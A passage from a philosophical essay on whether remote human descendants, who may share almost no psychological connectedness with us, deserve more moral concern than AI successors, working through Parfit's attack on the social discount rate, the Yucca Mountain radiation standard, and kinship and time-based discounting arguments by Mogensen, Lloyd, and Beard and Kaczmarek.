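Digital archives could hold far more of our beliefs than oral tradition or stone carvings, and they can be copied without errors, but someone has to keep making the copies. For an archive to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk of losing it in each century must be no more than about 1 in 14,000. Keeping many separate copies could make the risk that small, provided no single disaster or decision could destroy them all. Scholars today can read Babylonian omens without fearing the gods who were supposed to send them, and even a perfect archive would connect us only to people who read it and come to share some of what it contains.

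Very long lives would preserve less connectedness than they appear to. A person born this century who was still alive after a million years would be continuous with their youth but barely connected to it, since Methuselah loses nearly all his connectedness in the first thousandth of that time. A stored mind could keep its connectedness. The essay in The Conversation discusses brain emulation, a speculative technology that would scan a brain and rebuild its network in a computer, and mentions backups as one attraction. A backup that isn't running doesn't form new habits or forget old ones, so if someone started it after a million years, it would remember this century about as well as the original person did on the day of the scan. A few such people could be fully connected to us when everyone around them was not, but they would raise humanity's overall connectedness only slightly.

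Communities could also try to preserve their values through education, law, or perhaps machines built to enforce a founding charter. As with the archive, a value with a small chance of disappearing in each century will probably disappear within 10,000 centuries. People would also have to want to continue the effort, or be unable to stop it. Still, a civilisation with reliable copying and stable institutions might keep far more than any has so far, so the historical record can't rule out a large *f*.

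### What could make the share smaller

Pain has lasted for tens of millions of years at least partly because animals that couldn't feel it tended to die young. But genetic engineers could remove traits that evolution has preserved. They might replace pain with a warning signal that doesn't hurt, or make people less dependent on one another's company. Suppose, for illustration, that a human lineage has a 1% chance every thousand years of permanently editing away a particular trait. The trait's chance of lasting a million years is then 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%.

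According to the essay, humanity will probably split into several species. Some people will enhance their intelligence and moods, slow their ageing and alter their bodies, and over many generations they may become very unlike us. Others will refuse and call themselves the "real humans". They might live much as the Amish do now, protected by the society around them.

If this happens, the average *f* may mislead. If these traditional humans made up 1% of remote descendants and kept 30% of our links, while everyone else kept 0.1%, average connectedness would be about 0.4%. That is close enough to zero for most purposes, but the traditional minority would be three hundred times as connected to us as the majority. The second step of the parity argument would be true of most remote descendants but not of this minority.

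Machine enhancement could also speed up the loss. The same essay suggests that minds in software might think millions of times faster than biological ones, and could change themselves through an update instead of waiting for a new generation. If their values drift with how much they think, they could change more in one year than we would in a million. Such minds would not be remote descendants in the sense used here, because nobody would have given birth to them. But people born in the usual way who relied heavily on machines to think might still change at closer to machine speed.

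### Whether shared feelings count

Without large-scale engineering, remote descendants could lose all our memories, languages and customs and still share our capacities for pain, attachment and play. Whether the premise holds depends on whether these capacities count as psychological connectedness.

Parfit's list of psychological connections seems to include common features, since it covers any psychological feature that persists. But he also said that Eve and Quinquagesima, two of his imagined people who reproduce by dividing, were no longer connected, though they had lost only their distinctive links. Measured by distinctive links, our connectedness to remote descendants is almost certainly close to zero. No particular memory, project or belief is likely to survive that long, except perhaps in an archive or a backup. Hendrycks's measure gives a similar result, since common features count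 for little in it.

An objector can insist that common features count in full. Resemblance alone isn't enough, because a mouse's pain resembles ours without coming from us, and no one thinks mice are a continuation of humanity. The objector can reply that remote descendants, unlike mice, will feel pain because they inherited the capacity from us. That difference is real, but it concerns the capacity's origin, and Parfit allowed psychological links to have any cause, so inheritance by birth can't be the only way to form one.

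If common features do count, even a permanent share of 1% would end the parity between distant human descendants and AI successors on the discounting reading, provided that the AI successors had no such share. It would make no difference on the impartial reading.

Counting common features would also narrow the objection that nothing of us would live on in AI successors. If what lives on in remote descendants is mainly the ability to suffer, to love and to play, then the objection would apply only to machines that lack these abilities, and some machines might have them.

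## Radioactive waste and the people it could harm in the far future

The people the planners in New Mexico tried to warn may share no language with us, but radiation could still kill them. Buried waste therefore tests the third step of the parity argument, that a lack of connectedness does not disqualify remote descendants. If it did, we could bury the waste carelessly without doing wrong, as long as it leaked far enough in the future.

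Parfit began with a smaller accident, in which someone leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood and it wounds a child a hundred years later. On one view, morality covers only people who can harm or benefit each other. The child can do nothing to or for the person who left the glass, so on this view the injury has no moral importance. Parfit assumed that we should reject this view. He compared the case to shooting an arrow into a distant wood and wounding someone there. If the archer should have known that somebody might be in the wood, he is guilty of gross negligence. The victim's distance doesn't excuse him, and neither does his inability to identify the victim. Parfit thought that distance in time was no excuse either.

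He was attacking the social discount rate, which many economists use to reduce the value of future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. He objected to discounting welfare, including deaths, but not to correcting sums of money for inflation. He noted that some people had seriously proposed discounting deaths and other harms from nuclear waste in this way. This is a form of pure time discounting, which gives a person's welfare less weight only because it comes later.

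### The arithmetic of a discount rate

At a yearly discount rate of *r*, a harm *t* years from now has a weight of 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*, so one death now counts as much as (1 + *r*)^*t* deaths then.

| Years from now | Deaths equal to one death now, at 0.1% | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 132 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 145 | 39 billion |
| 10,000 | 22,000 | about 10^43 | about 10^212 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^434 | about 10^4,321 | about 10^21,189 |

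In the main text of his book, Parfit says that at a discount rate of 5%, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. His *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983) and an appendix to the book give a billion for 400 years, which is a mistake, since 1.05^400 is about 300 million. Even with the corrected figure, economists who discount deaths at this rate would have to say that killing one person next year is worse than killing a quarter of a billion people 400 years from now.

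Lowering the rate only postpones the problem. At 0.1% a year, the weight of a death takes almost 700 years to halve, but after a million years it has shrunk by a factor of about 10^434. The observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms, so no possible number of deaths among remote descendants could outweigh one person's headache today. For a death in a million years to count even half as much as a death now, the rate would have to be about 0.00007% a year, which is too low to affect any decision about the coming century. Any rate high enough to matter in an ordinary budget therefore gives remote descendants almost no weight.

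### What the discount rate stands in for

Parfit knew of six arguments for a social discount rate. One appeals to special relations such as kinship, which the choice between a stranger and a descendant will test. Four of the other five appeal to factors that may matter and tend to correlate with time. He replies that we should count those factors directly.

Predictions about the far future are often less reliable, but this doesn't mean that a harm matters less if it does happen. Someone who expects doctors to find a cure for radiation sickness within four centuries has a good reason to worry less about a leak 400 years from now, because the leak would probably kill fewer people. This reason has nothing to do with how much each death would matter.

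Probabilities also don't fall by a fixed percentage each year, and some rise, as when the containers that hold nuclear waste corrode. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) describes general corrosion at the proposed repository as certain to happen, and as more significant after the first 10,000 years than during them. The National Academy of Sciences had warned that some important exposures there might not occur for several hundred thousand years. A planner who used a discount rate as a substitute for probability would give the most dangerous period less weight than the safer years before it.

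Parfit found the argument from opportunity costs the hardest to assess. An early benefit can be worth more than a late one because people can reinvest it, but nobody can reinvest the enjoyment of a view. If a new airport destroys some beautiful countryside, people lose that enjoyment every year, and investment does not make the later losses smaller.

Compensation is a more difficult case. Suppose a policy will cause genetic deformities, and the government intends to pay each victim. If its investments return 5% a year, it has to set aside 95 cents now for each dollar it will owe next year, but only 38 cents for each dollar it will owe in twenty years. Later deformities are therefore cheaper to compensate, but they are no less bad for the people who have them, and the lower cost is irrelevant if the government is not going to pay. Parfit mentions that it might be unable to pay because it can't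 tell which deformities its policy caused. He makes a similar point about a small nuclear accident, where nobody might ever learn which people it killed. Victims can't be compensated if nobody can identify them, so the argument about compensation may often fail for leaking waste.

Another argument is that our successors will be richer than we are. An extra dollar would then do them less good, and many people think that even an equal benefit matters less when it goes to someone better off. Parfit accepted both points, but they don't apply if our successors turn out to be poor. They also have little bearing on radioactive waste, because dying of radiation at forty is nearly as bad for a rich person as for a poor one.

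Some economists fear that without a discount rate, people alive now could be required to make any sacrifice for a small benefit that lasted for ever, since the total benefit would eventually outweigh it. Parfit replied that these economists really believe that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount for later ones, which they can believe without thinking that later benefits matter less. If two precautions require the same sacrifice, and one would prevent a minor catastrophe soon while the other would prevent a major one much later, a discount rate can favour preventing the minor one, but a limit on sacrifice gives no reason to do so.

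The remaining argument is that a democratic government should discount the future if most of its citizens do. Parfit answered that a majority might want to fight an aggressive war and care nothing about the innocent foreigners it killed, but this would not show they were right not to care.

When a single discount rate represents many different considerations, people can choose it to suit the result they want. The editors of Parfit's *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, an abridged version, remarked that conservationists might argue for a high rate to block a dam whose benefits come slowly, and for a low one to save scarce resources for later generations. Parfit pointed out that distance in space also correlates with things that matter, since our families and fellow citizens mostly live nearer to us than foreigners do, yet nobody proposes discounting the effects of our actions by "n percent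 per yard".

### A rule that covers a million years

The American standard for the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain, 40 CFR Part 197, limits the radiation that a person living nearby may receive from the waste each year. The limit is set in millirem, and by a common estimate Americans receive 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

| Version | Limit for the first 10,000 years | Limit from then to one million years |
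|---|---|---|
| 2001 rule | 15 millirem | none |
| 2005 proposal | 15 millirem | 350 millirem |
| 2008 rule | 15 millirem | 100 millirem |

Congress had required the EPA to base its standard on the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. It recommended a limit that would apply at the time of greatest risk, within the roughly one million years that it expected the site's geology to remain stable. The state of Nevada, an environmental group called the Natural Resources Defense Council, and others sued. The D.C. Circuit (2004), a federal appeals court, struck down the 10,000-year cut-off because it was not "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's recommendations. The court ruled on what a statute required. As the EPA points out, the court did not find that the standards failed to protect people, and it did not have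 to decide what we owe to people in the far future.

The limit in the 2008 rule is nearly seven times higher after the first 10,000 years. The main reason the EPA gave for this was uncertainty, rather than the idea that later people have a weaker claim on us. Raising the limit because of that idea would have made the rule an official example of the discounting that Parfit attacked. The agency's analysts built a simplified model of the site in which the average dose was exactly 15 millirem at 10,000 years, and ran it forward to the time of the highest dose. By then the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the projected doses had grown about a hundredfold. The agency concluded that its models could not reliably distinguish small differences in dose so far ahead. It also quoted the International Commission on Radiological Protection's statement that allowing for uncertainty in this way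 "must not be misinterpreted as a reduction in the protection of future generations".

The agency chose 100 millirem because international bodies already recommend it as the limit for members of the public today. But today's limit covers nearly all artificial sources combined, except those such as medical treatment, while the later limit at Yucca Mountain allows the repository alone to account for all 100 millirem. The two limits therefore don't treat present and future people quite equally, even though the figure is the same.

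Uncertainty is also a questionable reason for a higher limit. A wider range of possible doses doesn't lower the average dose, and a cautious regulator might tighten the limit instead. Many people who commented on the 2005 proposal thought it unfair to future generations. But the limit rises only once, after 10,000 years, and then stays the same for 990,000 years, whereas a discount rate would raise it every year. If it had risen by 5% a year from the start, it would have passed 100 millirem within 39 years. Even at 0.1% a year, it would have reached about 330,000 millirem by the year 10,000, roughly a thousand times the natural dose.

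The rule also requires little information about the people it protects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, the Academy found no scientific basis for predicting how humans will behave thousands of years from now. The EPA therefore uses an imaginary resident who lives as people in nearby Amargosa Valley do today. A French waste disposal rule similarly assumes that people's diet and sensitivity to radiation will not change.

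These regulators made assumptions about the future residents so that engineers could calculate a dose, which depends on what people eat and drink and where they get their water. Someone who thinks that connectedness matters could object that the regulators made the residents matter by imagining them as people like us, but engineers don't need to know whether the residents will share any of our beliefs or values, and the rule would protect them in either case.

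### Victims who would not otherwise have existed

Parfit's main nuclear waste example has a complication that the broken glass and arrow examples don't. In what he calls the Risky Policy, a community buries its waste where no earthquake is likely for the next few centuries, which raises its standard of living slightly for a hundred years. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of forty.

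The choice of policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children. Parfit thought it plausible that after three centuries everyone in the community would owe their existence to the choice. The people killed by the radiation would never have been born under the safe policy, and their lives, though short, are worth living. So the risky policy is not worse for them, or for anyone else.

Parfit still thought that its effect was clearly bad, and he asked whether the victims' rights could explain why. He doubted that rights could be the whole explanation, partly because a victim who was glad to be alive might waive the right to a full life. He concluded that to explain the objection, we must also compare the people who will live with those who would have lived instead. If the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who do live are worse off than the others would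 have been. He suggested that if nobody could find a convincing general principle of this kind, it might be better to conceal the problem from the officials who decide about nuclear power.

This kind of objection is about how well future people will live, whoever they are, so it doesn't depend on any special tie between us and the victims. This fits the impartial reading of the parity argument. Anyone who based the objection on our connectedness to the victims would have to explain why that connectedness matters, given that the community could have had other descendants who were just as unconnected to it and whom the radiation would not have killed.

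### Prudence and morality

Parfit's attack on the social discount rate is consistent with his claim that a person may rationally care less about pain in forty years than about pain tomorrow, though the two can seem to conflict. He gave no weight to time itself in either case. He thought a person could care less about the later pain because of weaker psychological connectedness, and in defending this he assumed that delay alone can't make it rational to care less.

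The two cases also involve different kinds of concern. Parfit's discount reduces only the special concern that people have for themselves. On the mixed view, the weight I give myself is 1 plus ten times connectedness, so it falls from 11 today towards 1 as connectedness disappears. It never falls below 1, the baseline concern I would owe to a complete stranger. The people whom buried waste might kill are strangers, and their claim on us is only to this baseline concern.

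Parfit used the same baseline to criticise great imprudence, which he thought could be morally wrong even when it was not irrational. He suggested two ways to extend morality to cover it:

- An impartial principle of beneficence condemns anyone who accepts greater suffering later for smaller pleasures now, because this increases the total amount of suffering. It is no excuse that all the suffering will be one's own.
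- People may have special obligations to their future selves, as parents have to their children.

Parfit did not choose between an obligation based on a special relation to one's future self and the principle of beneficence, but they protect different people. The special obligation might weaken as the relation weakens, and it would then give the least protection to the future selves whom a person is most likely to neglect. The principle of beneficence still protects those distant selves because they can suffer, which is also why it protects people near a leaking repository.

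Parfit's view of imprudence also applies to public policy. Suppose the citizens of a country vote for a policy that gives them benefits now and larger burdens later, and that affects nobody else. Parfit thought that they might be acting wrongly, while most people would say that they are at worst irrational. He therefore thought that a social discount rate would always raise a moral question.

### Discounting for connectedness instead of time

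A defender of the discounting reading can accept nearly everything Parfit says about time. Parfit tells economists to name the fact that really matters and judge it on its merits, and the defender can reply that this fact is connectedness, for which time was only ever a proxy. Parfit refutes the view that remote descendants matter less because they will live later, but not the view that they matter less because they will have so little in common with us.

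His example of the broken glass doesn't settle this, since a child a hundred years from now would probably still share a good deal with us. But suppose the glass lies in the wood for 10,000 years and then wounds a child who speaks no language related to ours. It's hard to believe that the injury matters less for that reason. This judgement is about harming people through carelessness, and someone could accept it while denying that we have to make large sacrifices to benefit the same child.

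The defender also faces a numerical problem. If all our links to later people halved every thousand years, connectedness would shrink as if discounted at about 0.07% a year. One death now would then count for as much as about 10^301 deaths a million years from now. Parfit called it outrageous to count a billion later deaths for less than one death next year, and citing connectedness as the reason would make it no less outrageous. If 1% of our links never faded, the discount would be limited, and one death now would count for as much as a hundred deaths in a million years. The defender would then have to say only that killing one person today is worse than burying waste that will kill ninety-nine of our remote descendants.

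Connectedness can also differ between people who live at the same time. Suppose, as before, that a small traditional minority of remote descendants keeps 30% of our links while everyone else keeps 0.1%. If moral weight followed connectedness, a leak that killed one member of the minority would be as bad as one that killed 300 people outside it.

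## A living stranger or a distant descendant

Suppose a woman has one dose of a medicine that never spoils. She can give it to a stranger who will otherwise die today, or save it for a descendant who will otherwise die of the same disease in 500 years. If Parfit is right, the delay alone is no reason to favor the stranger. But family ties weaken with each generation, and she might care so little about a descendant twenty generations away that the stranger comes first.

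Philosophers have worked out in some detail what follows from fading kinship. Anyone who wants to discount for fading psychological connectedness faces the same choices, although the two differ, since close relatives can share few beliefs or habits.

### Discounting for kinship

Andreas Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* (2019) reconstructs the case for caring less about later generations because they are less closely related to us. The next generation includes our children, or our nieces and nephews if we have none. Common-sense morality permits or requires us to favour them strongly, and to favour our grandchildren too, but less. If this partiality keeps declining as the relationship becomes more distant, we may give each generation's welfare less weight than the previous generation's. Mogensen, a philosopher, calls this discounting for kinship.

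The discount depends on distance in the family tree, and time is only a convenient measure of that distance. Mogensen uses "kinship" broadly, as anthropologists do, to mean whatever relationships give family members reasons to favour one another. He takes no position on whether kinship must involve biology.

Delta, the Greek letter in his title, is the economists' symbol for the rate of pure time preference. In the debate over climate policy, William Nordhaus set it at 1.5% a year, while Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1%, solely to allow for the risk of human extinction. Stern nevertheless described the appeal to special ties as the "only ethical argument" for a positive rate that had "some traction".

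A common objection to any such rate is that being born later can't lower a person's moral status. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think that other people have a lower status than she does, or that everyone else ought to favour her. His reason for favouring her is agent-relative, meaning it depends on his relationship to her. So a person can matter less to us without having any defect, which already makes it doubtful that a weak tie could disqualify anybody.

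### Grave harms

Parfit spent about a page on the idea and raised two objections to using it to defend the standard discount rate. One is that special relations make no difference when we inflict grave harms. Suppose the American government decides to resume atmospheric nuclear tests and expects the fallout to kill several people. Parfit asked whether it should move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the dead would be foreigners. He thought not, and suggested taking the same view of the harms we impose on our remote successors.

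Mogensen has two replies. First, as in Parfit's Risky Policy, the people affected in the distant future may owe their existence to our choice, and on some accounts the choice then can't harm them. A rule about inflicting harm may therefore apply to few of the cases that matter. Second, he thinks special relations matter to the ethics of harm. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but the reasons against doing so are much stronger if that one is your child.

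The trolley case is good evidence against Parfit's general claim, but it shows only that killing your own child is worse than killing a stranger. It gives no reason to think killing a stranger is less bad than it would be if nobody had children. If the people living above a leaking waste repository are strangers to us in every way that matters, our reason not to kill them is still as strong as our reason not to kill a stranger today.

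### Only the addition fades

Parfit's other objection is that a standard discount rate never stops reducing the weight of later people, whereas a discount for kinship should level off. He allowed that effects on our children should perhaps concern us more than effects on our grandchildren, but doubted that effects on the fifteenth generation should concern us more than effects on the sixteenth. We owe some concern to complete strangers, and it would be odd to owe our own descendants less.

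Mogensen accepts this. He describes kinship as a "top up" on the concern that we owe to everyone, and only the top-up declines. A simple formula, which is not his, shows the structure:

weight of generation *n* = 1 + *k* × *r*^*n*

The 1 is baseline concern, *k* is the extra weight we give ourselves, and *r* is the share of that extra weight that remains after each generation. The table uses *k* = 499, *r* = 1/2 and generations of 25 years, and compares the result with a constant discount of 1.5% a year.

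| Generation | Years from now | Weight | Compared with our own weight | At a constant 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 25 | 250.5 | 1/2 | 1/1.5 |
| 5 | 125 | 16.6 | 1/30 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 250 | 1.5 | 1/336 | 1/41 |
| 20 | 500 | 1.0005 | 1/500 | 1/1,710 |
| 40 | 1,000 | just over 1 | 1/500 | 1/3,000,000 |
| 40,000 | 1,000,000 | just over 1 | 1/500 | about 1/10^6,466 |

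The kinship discount is much steeper at first, but it is nearly complete after twenty generations. The constant rate reduces the weight below 1/500 after about 417 years and continues to reduce it after that.

For the woman with the medicine, the stranger has a weight of 1 and her descendant has a weight of 1.0005, a difference so small that 2,001 strangers would outweigh 2,000 such descendants. Adding more generations between her and the descendant can never bring the descendant's weight below the stranger's.

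Mogensen turns this into a test for any discount. We should value one of ourselves above a given number of distant descendants only if we would also value one of ourselves above the same number of living strangers. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, one person today counts for as much as 1,710 people 500 years from now. Anyone who accepts this rate must also value one of us above 1,710 strangers alive today, which Mogensen thinks would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". In the 2019 paper, he suggests that the weight of later people should plausibly never drop below 1/500 of our own.

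He doesn't derive the 500 from anything more basic. The formula's floor is 1/(1 + *k*), so it depends on how far we may favour ourselves over strangers, and people disagree about that. Mogensen notes that we usually let parents buy an expensive present for a child who would be happy with a cheap one, even though the money saved could help children in extreme poverty. This seems to let them give their own child's welfare hundreds or thousands of times more weight than a stranger's. He thinks morality requires some partiality towards closer relatives, but much less than it permits. If it required us to count our own children only ten times as much as strangers, the required discount would stop at a tenth.

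The choice of *r* matters less. With *r* = 1/2, the fifth generation has nearly twice the weight of the sixth, and Parfit doubted that there should be any difference between them. With *r* = 1/10, their weights would be 1.005 and 1.0005, and the floor would be unchanged.

Even with a floor of 1/500, our obligations could be very large, because a trillion remote descendants would count for as much as two billion of us. Mogensen admits that discounting for kinship doesn't remove the economists' worry about excessive sacrifice, and he thinks we should be open to the possibility that morality requires very great sacrifices.

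### Changes of mind between generations

A discount that levels off also leads to the reversals of preference that Ahmed criticised in the case of Alice. Suppose one policy would save 100 people in the tenth generation from now and another would save 130 in the eleventh. With the weights in the table, the second policy scores higher, by about 162 to 149. Nine generations later, those people will be the children and grandchildren of whoever is deciding. The first policy will then score much higher, because children count for almost twice as much as grandchildren.

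Mogensen answers that inconsistency is a fault only within a single, fairly unified outlook. If you believe something and I deny it, that doesn't make either of us irrational. A society nine generations from now will consist entirely of other people, with their own children to favour. This reply is stronger than the similar defence of Alice, because on Parfit's own account she has hardly changed between Monday and Tuesday.

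It does give each generation a reason to restrict the next one's choices. Today's citizens would want to lock in the second policy because they know their successors will want to switch to the first. That may be regrettable, but a father who leaves money in trust for his grandchildren because he expects his children to spend it is not obviously confused.

### The whole of humanity as one family

Kinship seems to give most people no reason to discount most of the future. A Norwegian with no relatives in Bangladesh is no more related to Bangladeshis living now than to those who will live in 2200, so kinship gives her no reason to help the first group before the second. Discounting for kinship also can't produce a single rate for everyone, because people have different descendants.

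Mogensen answers that, for a problem such as climate change, the question is what "the world community now" should do, and that this community can have reasons of partiality that none of its members has individually. In his example, three people are drowning: Hiroko's son Kasei, Nadezhda's daughter Nikki, and Zoya, a stranger to all of them. Hiroko and Nadezhda can save exactly two people, and only by working together. Hiroko has no reason to prefer saving Kasei and Nikki to saving Kasei and Zoya, since Nikki and Zoya are both strangers to her. Nadezhda likewise has no reason to prefer saving Nikki and Kasei to saving Nikki and Zoya. Yet it seems clear that the two women together have most reason to save their two children.

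Likewise, people alive today may together have more reason to care about the next generation, who will be their children, than about later ones. Mogensen calls this global collectivism. As long as all future humans descend from people alive now, the community can apply one declining discount to everyone. In the journal version, *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, Mogensen (2022) keeps this idea and again claims that the limits on discounting for kinship largely do not apply to decisions that concern the whole world.

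Global collectivism doesn't have to treat humanity as a single person, an idea Parfit thought absurd. Mogensen mentions that the students in his class can be twelve in number although no single student is, and the members of a group might have reasons collectively in a similar way. But he leaves open who belongs to the world community and how its reasons arise from those of its members. Hiroko has a reason to favour Kasei because she is his mother. No larger group she belongs to is his mother, so her reason can't simply pass to the group.

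The woman gives the person dying today, a stranger to her, a weight of 1, so the decision about the medicine is nearly a tie. The world community counts that person as one of its own, with a weight of 500, and gives the woman's descendant a weight of about 1. It therefore favors the person alive now by about 500 to 1.

Mogensen's test still sets a minimum weight for our descendants if everyone alive belongs to one world community. The test compares descendants with living strangers, so without any strangers it might seem to allow any discount. But Mogensen credits Alex Dietz with the point that we could have discovered humans living on other planets who were not members of our community. It's an accident that there are none, and that accident shouldn't affect how steeply we may discount our descendants. We should therefore ask how much we would favour ourselves over those people if they existed,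 and count our descendants for at least as much as them.

Mogensen's imaginary strangers are human, so to apply his test to artificial minds we must also assume that we owe baseline concern to any being whose welfare counts, whatever it is made of. Suppose we accept this, and astronomers find a planet of machines that suffer and enjoy their lives as we do. The machines aren't related to us and share none of our history, so they have a weight of exactly 1. The weight of humans a million years from now is greater by less than one part in 10^12,000. So if we may not ignore the machines, no discount can justify ignoring our remote descendants.

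If people build artificial minds whose welfare counts, the strangers in this test will be real. Someone could still reject the premise and say that machines deserve a lower baseline, or none, because they aren't human. That would be a claim about what humanity is worth in itself rather than how much we share with the machines, and the AI successors of this century will test it.

### Nearness in time as a reason in itself

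In *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*, the philosopher Harry Lloyd (2021) argues that nearness in time always strengthens some of our duties, including the duty to save lives, even when kinship, wealth and probability are equal. Parfit and most other moral philosophers reject this view.

Lloyd's main example is a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two missile launchers. One will fire in five days and kill the 5,000 people of a nearby town. The other will fire in seventy years and kill the 6,000 people who will then live in another town. She can disarm only one. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought she should save the 5,000, even when he added that the two towns would be very similar.

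To agree with them, she has to give each later life less than five-sixths of the weight of an earlier one, a discount of at least 0.26% a year. If that rate were constant, one life now would outweigh a billion lives about 8,000 years from now. Lloyd finds such results extremely implausible and concludes that the weight given to future lives has to level off above zero.

The survey evidence is mixed. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution 100 years from now would be as bad as one next year. Lloyd replies that two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent one of them. When Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to match one that saves 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324. But Frederick suspected that the question itself might lead people to think they should discount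 later lives. Respondents may also have doubted that those lives would be saved. Lloyd draws no firm conclusion from the study.

Lloyd also suggests why time could matter. Each person can affect only a limited region of space and time, because nothing travels faster than light and nobody can change the past. Lloyd calls this a region of moral concern, because it contains every event that the person could have a duty to influence. The woman in the bunker can affect almost everything that the first town's people will be able to affect five days from now, including the events of the following decades. By the time the second town's missile is due, those decades will have passed, and its people will be unable to affect them. The woman and the first town's people therefore share a moral burden that the second town's people do not, and Lloyd thinks that this relationship could create special obligations,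 as friendship does.

This also lets him answer Parfit's comparison with a discount "per yard". If two people need saving at the same future moment, then however far apart those people are, their regions are the same size and both lie wholly inside ours. So the argument gives no reason to save the closer one.

Lloyd says he doesn't yet know how best to define the degree of overlap, which is a serious gap. Suppose that all these regions end a billion years from now and that we measure overlap as the share of our own region that a later person has left. Since light spreads in three dimensions, the size of a region grows with the fourth power of the time remaining. A delay of seventy years then reduces the overlap by about 0.00003%, far less than the sixth that the bunker case requires. A delay of a million years reduces it by 0.4%. On this natural measure, Lloyd's explanation supports almost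 no discount, so he would need a different measure to justify his original judgement.

Lloyd's view also gives little support to anyone who wants to favour remote descendants over AI successors. His explanation applies to moral agents, beings that can have duties, and an artificial moral agent would share as much of our region as a human living at the same date. On the measure just described, this century's AI successors would share slightly more of it than humans a million years from now. Machines that could suffer but had no duties would not get the extra weight, though Lloyd thinks we would still have a general duty to save them from unnecessary harm.

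### Who else can help

Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also argue that our concern should decline with time, but they don't accept Lloyd's reason. If people alive today had owned slaves, they would have shared a duty to pay reparations. Later generations could not have shared that duty, because nobody can act in the past. Beard and Kaczmarek find it absurd that the mere possibility of sharing such a duty should make us owe more to one another.

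Beard and Kaczmarek's own argument starts from the fact that people can help later generations but not earlier ones. People in the future can therefore receive help from us and from everyone who lives between us and them, while people alive today can receive it only from one another. Beard and Kaczmarek compare this to a mining disaster in which injured miners lie in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that can be used only from A to B. The able miners in A can help in either shaft, but those in B can help only in B. If every able miner cared equally about all the injured, those in B would receive more care in total. They conclude that the miners in A should care more about the injured in A than about those in B.

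They add that the duty to help seems stronger when there are fewer people to share it. In shaft C, two able miners could save a third. In shaft D, 200 able miners could save 100 others, each saving one. If one able miner in C refuses to help, the whole burden falls on the other, whereas in D 100 could refuse and everyone would still live.

On this view, the woman should probably give her medicine to the stranger, because only people alive today can save him, while twenty generations will have the chance to save her descendant. This reason doesn't depend on how much she has in common with either of them. Beard and Kaczmarek want everyone to receive an equal amount of care, and think it absurd to say that present wellbeing is simply more valuable than future wellbeing.

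The argument depends on the assumption that later people will help. Beard and Kaczmarek raise the case where we know they won't, call it an important challenge, and leave it for future work. Later people also can't help when only we can act. If humanity dies out this century, nobody will be left to correct our mistake. Beard and Kaczmarek think that a preference for present wellbeing only slightly weakens our reasons to prevent extinction.

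One of their proposals is less favourable to remote people. They think it unfair to burden earlier generations merely because those generations can bear the burden more efficiently, and they suggest that we need not pay for a future benefit unless it exceeds the cost by more than the long-term rate of interest. If that rate compounds in the usual way, the required benefit grows as fast as it would under a social discount rate, so even at 1% no benefit to remote descendants could be large enough. But the proposal limits what present people have to sacrifice. It does not permit them to harm anyone, and it would apply equally to human and artificial beneficiaries living at the same date.

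### Which reading survives

The discounting reading of the parity argument works only if fading connectedness reduces a person's whole moral claim on us. Distant kinship doesn't do this, and there is good reason to think that weak connectedness doesn't either. An isolated people might share no language, religion or remembered history with us. If moral claims rested on such links, theirs would already be weak, and poisoning their river would matter less than poisoning our neighbours' well. Few people would accept this. They might feel a special duty to their neighbours, but they wouldn't think that the strangers' lives counted for little.

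If that is right, baseline concern doesn't depend on connectedness, so losing connectedness can't reduce it. The discounting reading can then apply only to the extra favour we may show to ourselves and those close to us. On the impartial reading, remote descendants will have lost that extra favour and AI successors may never have had it, but any of them whose welfare counts can still have the same claim to our concern as a stranger.

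Lloyd's view would overturn this result only without its floor. He keeps the floor because he thinks we have a general duty to save people, which comes before any special obligation. But he notes that some writers, perhaps including the philosopher Joseph Heath, might let the discount reduce people's claims towards zero. Humans a million years from now would then have almost no claim on us. AI successors in this century would keep most of theirs because they would be close to us in time, so the parity argument would fail too, though not in the way its opponents hope.

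The discounting reading can be revived only if connectedness multiplies all of a being's welfare, leaving no baseline that counts regardless of connectedness. Hendrycks's formula does this when it counts each being's wellbeing in proportion to its connectedness. Anyone who adopts the formula in that form must accept that the claims of a stranger dying today also depend on how much of our own pattern that stranger carries.

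## Descendants who reject our values and strangers who share them

In the arguments so far, remote descendants have at least as strong a moral claim on us as strangers do, however little we share with them. In a post for the Canadian Philosophical Association, Adam Morton imagines descendants whom we ought to oppose. They reject what we consider valuable, perhaps to the point of torturing children as an art form, and they think their ancestors so primitive and deluded that they don't identify with us at all. Their rival is another species that does not descend from us but supports what we care about most. Morton concludes that if we can do anything now to help that species against our descendants, we should do it.

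Morton reaches this conclusion by asking why we promote the interests of future humans. His two main reasons are that they will see the world much as we do, and that they will identify with us as we identify with them. Neither reason applies to the torturers. He also distinguishes what we value from what we merely want. Someone who wants a cup of tea doesn't need anyone else to want her to have it, but someone who values kindness to children wants everyone who can promote it, including members of other species, to value it too.

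Morton thinks the same idea has a harsh consequence within a single life. If a future person will be biologically continuous with you but will keep none of your point of view and strive for nothing that matters to you, you should work against that person's interests. Parfit's view that we can wrong our future selves as we can wrong other people seems better. Even if Methuselah at 900 cares only about playing bowls, which bored him in his youth, it would be wrong for his younger self to poison him.

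### Cruelty and mere difference

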